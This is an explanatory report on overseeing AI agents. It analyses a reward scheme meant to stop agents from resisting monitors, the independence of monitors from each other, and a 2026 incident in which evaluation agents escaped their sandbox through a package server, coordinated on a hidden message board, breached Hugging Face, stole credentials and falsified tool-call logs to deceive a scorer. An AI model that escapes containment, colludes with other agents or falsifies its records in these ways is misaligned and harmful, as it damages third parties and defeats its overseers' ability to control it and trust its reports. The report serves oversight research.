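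The approval also must not depend on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and based approval of the rewritten application on how well the copy did. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the text. Developers who try to improve their approvals by checking results can therefore bring back the problem that approval was meant to solve.

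### A goal that gives no reason to resist monitoring

A theoretical proposal called the monitorability transformation tries to make an agent indifferent to being watched without changing its task. It uses "monitorability" in an unusual sense, to mean that a monitor's presence doesn't change what the agent does. An agent could have this property and still write reasoning that nobody can interpret.

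The method gives the agent a free option to override the monitor, for instance by cancelling its report. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to use this option. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, override) be the total reward that the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action *a* in state *s*, overrode the monitor and then continued as well as possible. The new reward is

*Q*(*s*, *a*, override) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts the monitor, 0 if it overrides it)

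where δ is a small bonus. The agent is thus paid as if it had overridden the monitor, whether it did or not, and gets slightly more if it didn't.

Suppose an action is worth 10 points if nobody interferes and 6 on average if a monitor is watching. The agent could also spend 1 point's worth of effort on deceiving the monitor, which would leave 9 points. With δ = 0.1, its choices are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
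|---|---|---|
| Act openly and accept the monitor | 6 | 10.1 |
| Act openly and override the monitor | 10 | 10 |
| Deceive the monitor and accept it | 9 | 9.1 |
| Deceive the monitor and override it | 9 | 9 |

Under the original goal, an agent without the override option would deceive the monitor, because deception scores 9 and the alternative scores 6. Under the new goal, overriding is better than deception because it takes no effort, and the bonus makes accepting the monitor better than either.

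This works only if the agent considers only the reward for its present action. If it also counted future rewards, and the monitor might stop it from earning another 50 points, it would give up a bonus of 0.1 to avoid that. Developers can give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect, so that nothing the monitor does later can reduce the reward. The agent can still pursue long-term aims, because *Q* includes their value.

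Both this proposal and MONA use a short-sighted agent and put the foresight into the reward. In MONA the foresight comes from the overseer, which limits what the agent can learn. In this proposal it comes from the model's own estimate of *Q*, so in theory the agent performs as well as before, but it also keeps any bad aims it had. If cheating on a test is worth 10 points, the agent will cheat openly, and the monitor has to recognise the cheating and stop it.

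No experiments have tested the proposal. The argument for it applies to an agent that maximises the new reward perfectly, which a trained language model may not do. The agent must also sometimes override its monitor during training to learn the value of doing so. An obvious first experiment would train one model with the original reward and another with the new one, on programming tasks where cheating is possible, and compare how often each tries to evade the monitor.

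### Independent evidence

Whatever the agent's incentives, an overseer is safer with evidence the agent can't alter. Agents falsified some of their own records during an intrusion in July 2026, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concluded from this that a record made inside a boundary can't prove that the boundary held.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested a monitor that was separate from the agent's software. In some programming runs, researchers made that software report a failed test as passed, both to the agent and in the written record. The monitor took the test's result from a log of what the program had done in its isolated environment. It flagged all 11 runs in which the false report occurred and none of the 14 normal runs. The sample was small, and the agent was also misled by the false report and did not try to fool the monitor. Still, the written record alone could not have revealed the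 contradiction.

In the server room, an independent thermometer would send its readings to a system on which the agent has no account. This isn't enough if the agent can control what the sensor is exposed to. The agent in the grid, for example, put a box in front of the camera and never altered its signal. Several thermometers in different places would be harder to manipulate, especially if one were inside a server and the agent couldn't direct air at it.

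Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having, but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors while the system keeps searching for ways around them.

Monitors also need to be independent of each other. The chance that two monitors both miss a violation is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

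If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, 1% of violations will get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of what the first one misses, 6% will get past both, and the second adds much less than its own error rate suggests. An overseer can estimate how many of the first monitor's misses the second will also miss by testing the second on violations that the first is known to have missed.

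Two copies of the same language model reading the same transcript will probably make many of the same errors. Monitors that use different evidence are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) gives an example from simulated robots that involved no tampering. A robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand, and the simulator's built-in check reported success while the robot was still holding the mouse above the stand. A separate model that used views of the scene from several angles detected that the task was unfinished.

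An overseer can also keep one sensor or monitor out of training and use it only to check the others. If the server-room agent earns its reward from the wall thermometers, a rising temperature on a held-out sensor inside the servers would reveal that the agent had learned to cool the walls. The developers would then have to avoid using that sensor as a target for retraining, because it would in effect become part of the reward.

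## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as seen by each kind of monitor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report includes enough dates to compare the timing of each warning with that of the breach. In the report, OpenAI also claims that two monitors that weren't running at the time would have caught the agents.

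The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments and left out some of the safeguards in its products to measure everything the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a member of Redwood Research.

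Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they shared a server that supplied software packages, and some found a way to leave messages on it. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make a forbidden solution look legitimate.

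### The warnings and the breach

The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's systems was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The table counts days from that date.

| Date | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI staff notice an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool detects unusual activity on the internal network | 14 before |
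| 4 July | The package server stops working | 7 before |
| 5 July | After an alert, responders find that agents have had administrator access to the server | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity by internal accounts | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 after |

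All the automatic alerts came from monitoring networks, services and accounts. Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning as they worked. Even a very small gap in monitoring can include the most dangerous work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these evaluations, and contrasts this with OpenAI's figure that less than 0.1% of traffic lacked monitoring.

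OpenAI did not learn from Hugging Face's disclosure that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a separate attack by agents against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert. Responders investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to connect them to the Hugging Face intrusion.

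### How responders read the early warnings

Judging only by the dates, monitoring effects worked well, because it produced an automatic warning two weeks before the breach. Staff made their observation even earlier, in May, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it came from the agents' reasoning, their actions or a record of their effects.

On 27 June, responders traced the network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't have to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like intruders.

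The evidence on 5 July was harder to dismiss, because agents had held administrator access to the server since 26 June. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It reported the flaw to the server's developer and resumed the tests on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

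The repaired server went online at 01:16 on 6 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had used it to reach the internet again. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP, Küsters argues that fixing a particular flaw is no longer enough to contain an AI system, because the system may find another route to the same result. The research model had also trained while agents had a message board and internet access, so rebuilding the server couldn't remove what the model had learned from them.

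OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Responders could tell from the state of the server that agents had taken control of it, but not why, or whether the agents knew they were going beyond their task. The agents' chain of thought could have shown both. One agent that METR quotes wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

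### Slow preparation and fast harm

The agents' preparations took weeks. An agent first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, 82 days before the breach, and the first request for help followed on 12 May. An overseer who tracked what agents wrote to the server might have noticed the change in May or June, although it is easy to know what to track after an incident. The volume of activity drew attention only when it took the server down.

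The harm developed at a different pace from the preparations. Agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first leak. About eleven and a half hours after that leak, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine. In under 13 more hours, they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines).

The time left to respond therefore shrank from weeks to minutes. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July left days to stop the tests, but an alarm set off by the first leak would have left less than half an hour to keep the credentials from spreading among the agents.

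The same problem arose inside OpenAI on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, and the delay let them reach part of the system meant to detect them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

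### Two claims made with hindsight

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before the breach and often described what they were doing. A day's notice would also have been ample, since responders took less than six hours to start stopping the runs on 19 July. However, a page would have helped only if responders had judged it more serious than the alert in June.

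The other claim is about auto-review, an action check in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. A second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. Unlike a page to the security team, it could have blocked those actions without waiting for a person.

OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or what it means by "most". The remaining actions matter because the agents shared what they learned. If the reviewer missed one agent's successful method, that agent could have posted it for hundreds of others to use.

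OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, made both claims when it already knew what had happened. It acknowledges that hindsight has made its retrospective searches better at finding this kind of behaviour. If hindsight has also improved its current monitors, their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. OpenAI doesn't report how often either monitor would have raised a false alarm. A replay also can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal. METR didn't check these claims because its investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

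OpenAI adds that its products' safety classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because the test consists of hacking and the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too. An action check can separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones only if it is given information about which systems the agent may attack.

The test environment already had a simple check of that kind. On 9 July, its network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. But they didn't cover every route, and the agent then got out through the package server, which it was allowed to use.

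### One transcript and millions

Küsters doubts that reading the agents' reasoning would have helped much in practice. He distinguishes finding a fault in one transcript afterwards from raising a usable alarm across millions of transcripts as they are written. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a million harmless transcripts would give staff 1,000 alarms to check.

This is a real difficulty for any monitor, but the incident is poor evidence for it, because the reasoning monitors weren't running on these evaluations. Küsters took the fact that they raised no alerts as a sign of their weakness. He wrote after OpenAI had described the intrusion at a conference in early August, but before it published its technical report.

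Many agents also misbehaved during the test. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. A monitor that flagged only 1% of those 1,200 would have raised about 12 correct alarms in a few days, all from the same test. An overseer who grouped alarms by test could have spotted the pattern even if individual alarms were unreliable. To answer Küsters fully, OpenAI would have to publish how many other times its current monitor would have paged someone during the same weeks.

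METR's work gives some idea of how hard it is to read such records well. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Over six days at OpenAI, they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. They searched the same transcripts many times and also analysed the message board, so this isn't what routine monitoring would cost.

They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but couldn't rule it out. An overseer who relies on a model to monitor another copy of itself faces the same uncertainty, with much less time to check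 the answers.

### Whether the agents altered their records

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had found the answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI hadn't set up this check, but the belief alone led the agents to start a large effort to falsify the record. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research told Fortune this effort included a big project to tamper with the logs of the agents' actions.

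OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had successfully falsified some tool calls. These transcripts showed a different command from the one that had run, or an output that the command hadn't produced.

Both accounts could be true if they refer to different things. An agent can cause a log to record false information without altering the log, by interfering with the system that runs the agent's commands. OpenAI may be saying only that the agents never edited the stored logs. But to know what the agents did, an overseer needs logs that are accurate as well as unedited.

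METR's findings suggest that the problem was limited. Every falsified call it found was an obvious small-scale test. The agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, and METR saw no case where an agent succeeded in editing a record afterwards. But METR warns that its classifiers missed some falsified calls, and that successful tampering might leave no evidence. The period it examined also ended before agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems, between 13 and 19 July.

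The agents showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of not training on the chain of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about who read it. If so, the policy kept the reasoning honest in an incident where the record of actions had become less reliable. OpenAI also found that the models' reasoning was very explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

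The agents also directed their deception mainly at the scorer. Both organisations found little evidence that agents tried to mislead people, but METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Other late discoveries

In another case, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. That delay of about two months was longer than the time between the June network alert and OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face breach.

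*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models also breached real organisations, in misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the first of those evaluations, but it may have found out earlier. Axios adds that Meta reported in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

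In tests like these, developers remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. They therefore need monitoring most during these tests, but have often had the fewest monitors in place for them.

### OpenAI's revised monitoring

After the intrusion, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models. Until then, it had concentrated on the internal use of programming agents. The monitors look at reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs such as cheating, sabotage or attempts to get round a safeguard. The response to an alarm has several steps:

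1. The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity.
2. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still developing this step in August.

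The third step requires responders to have a reason to let a suspicious run continue. On 27 June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Together, the two targets allow up to an hour between a flag and a pause. If they had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, well before agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43. But an hour would have been too long if the alarm had come at the first leak from Hugging Face, because the credentials were on the message board within 26 minutes. Meeting the targets would protect against such a leak only if a monitor raised the alarm while the agents were still preparing.

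OpenAI is also adding monitors that don't depend on what an agent writes. Sensors on individual machines monitor for unusual activity, and decoys raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Separate network controls restrict where agents can send data, and OpenAI says a compromised service shouldn't be able to change them. New tools will let responders stop every run of a particular test at once. The company is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between runs, which staff saw in both May and June.

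These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and some of the measures were unfinished when it published them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said on 18 November that it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. That would close the gap that left the ExploitGym agents' transcripts unread, but the statement doesn't show how well the monitors perform.

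### What companies report about their monitors

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines what outsiders can learn about how well offline monitoring works. In offline monitoring, a model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and passes suspicious ones to a person. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell from this information how well either system works overall.

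Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then get through later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

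The missing figures can make a large difference, because an attack has to pass every stage before anyone responds:

share of attacks escalated = share flagged × share that reaches a person × share that the person escalates

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. Only about half of the attacks would lead to a response, although the company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. The June alert failed at the last stage because the people who investigated it let the run continue.

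GovAI recommends that companies publish the second and third of these shares, as well as the proportion of model output they monitor for each kind of use and the time between an attack and its detection. Incomplete coverage is a common weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an earlier review in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out all traffic outside Claude Code and all calls to subagents. The paper also says that developers don't disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor.

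Finally, GovAI recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The ExploitGym agents divided their work among hundreds of transcripts, and an agent could contribute by passing on a credential or testing another agent's method. A monitor could do well on transcripts that each contain a complete attack and still miss one spread over 700 agents.
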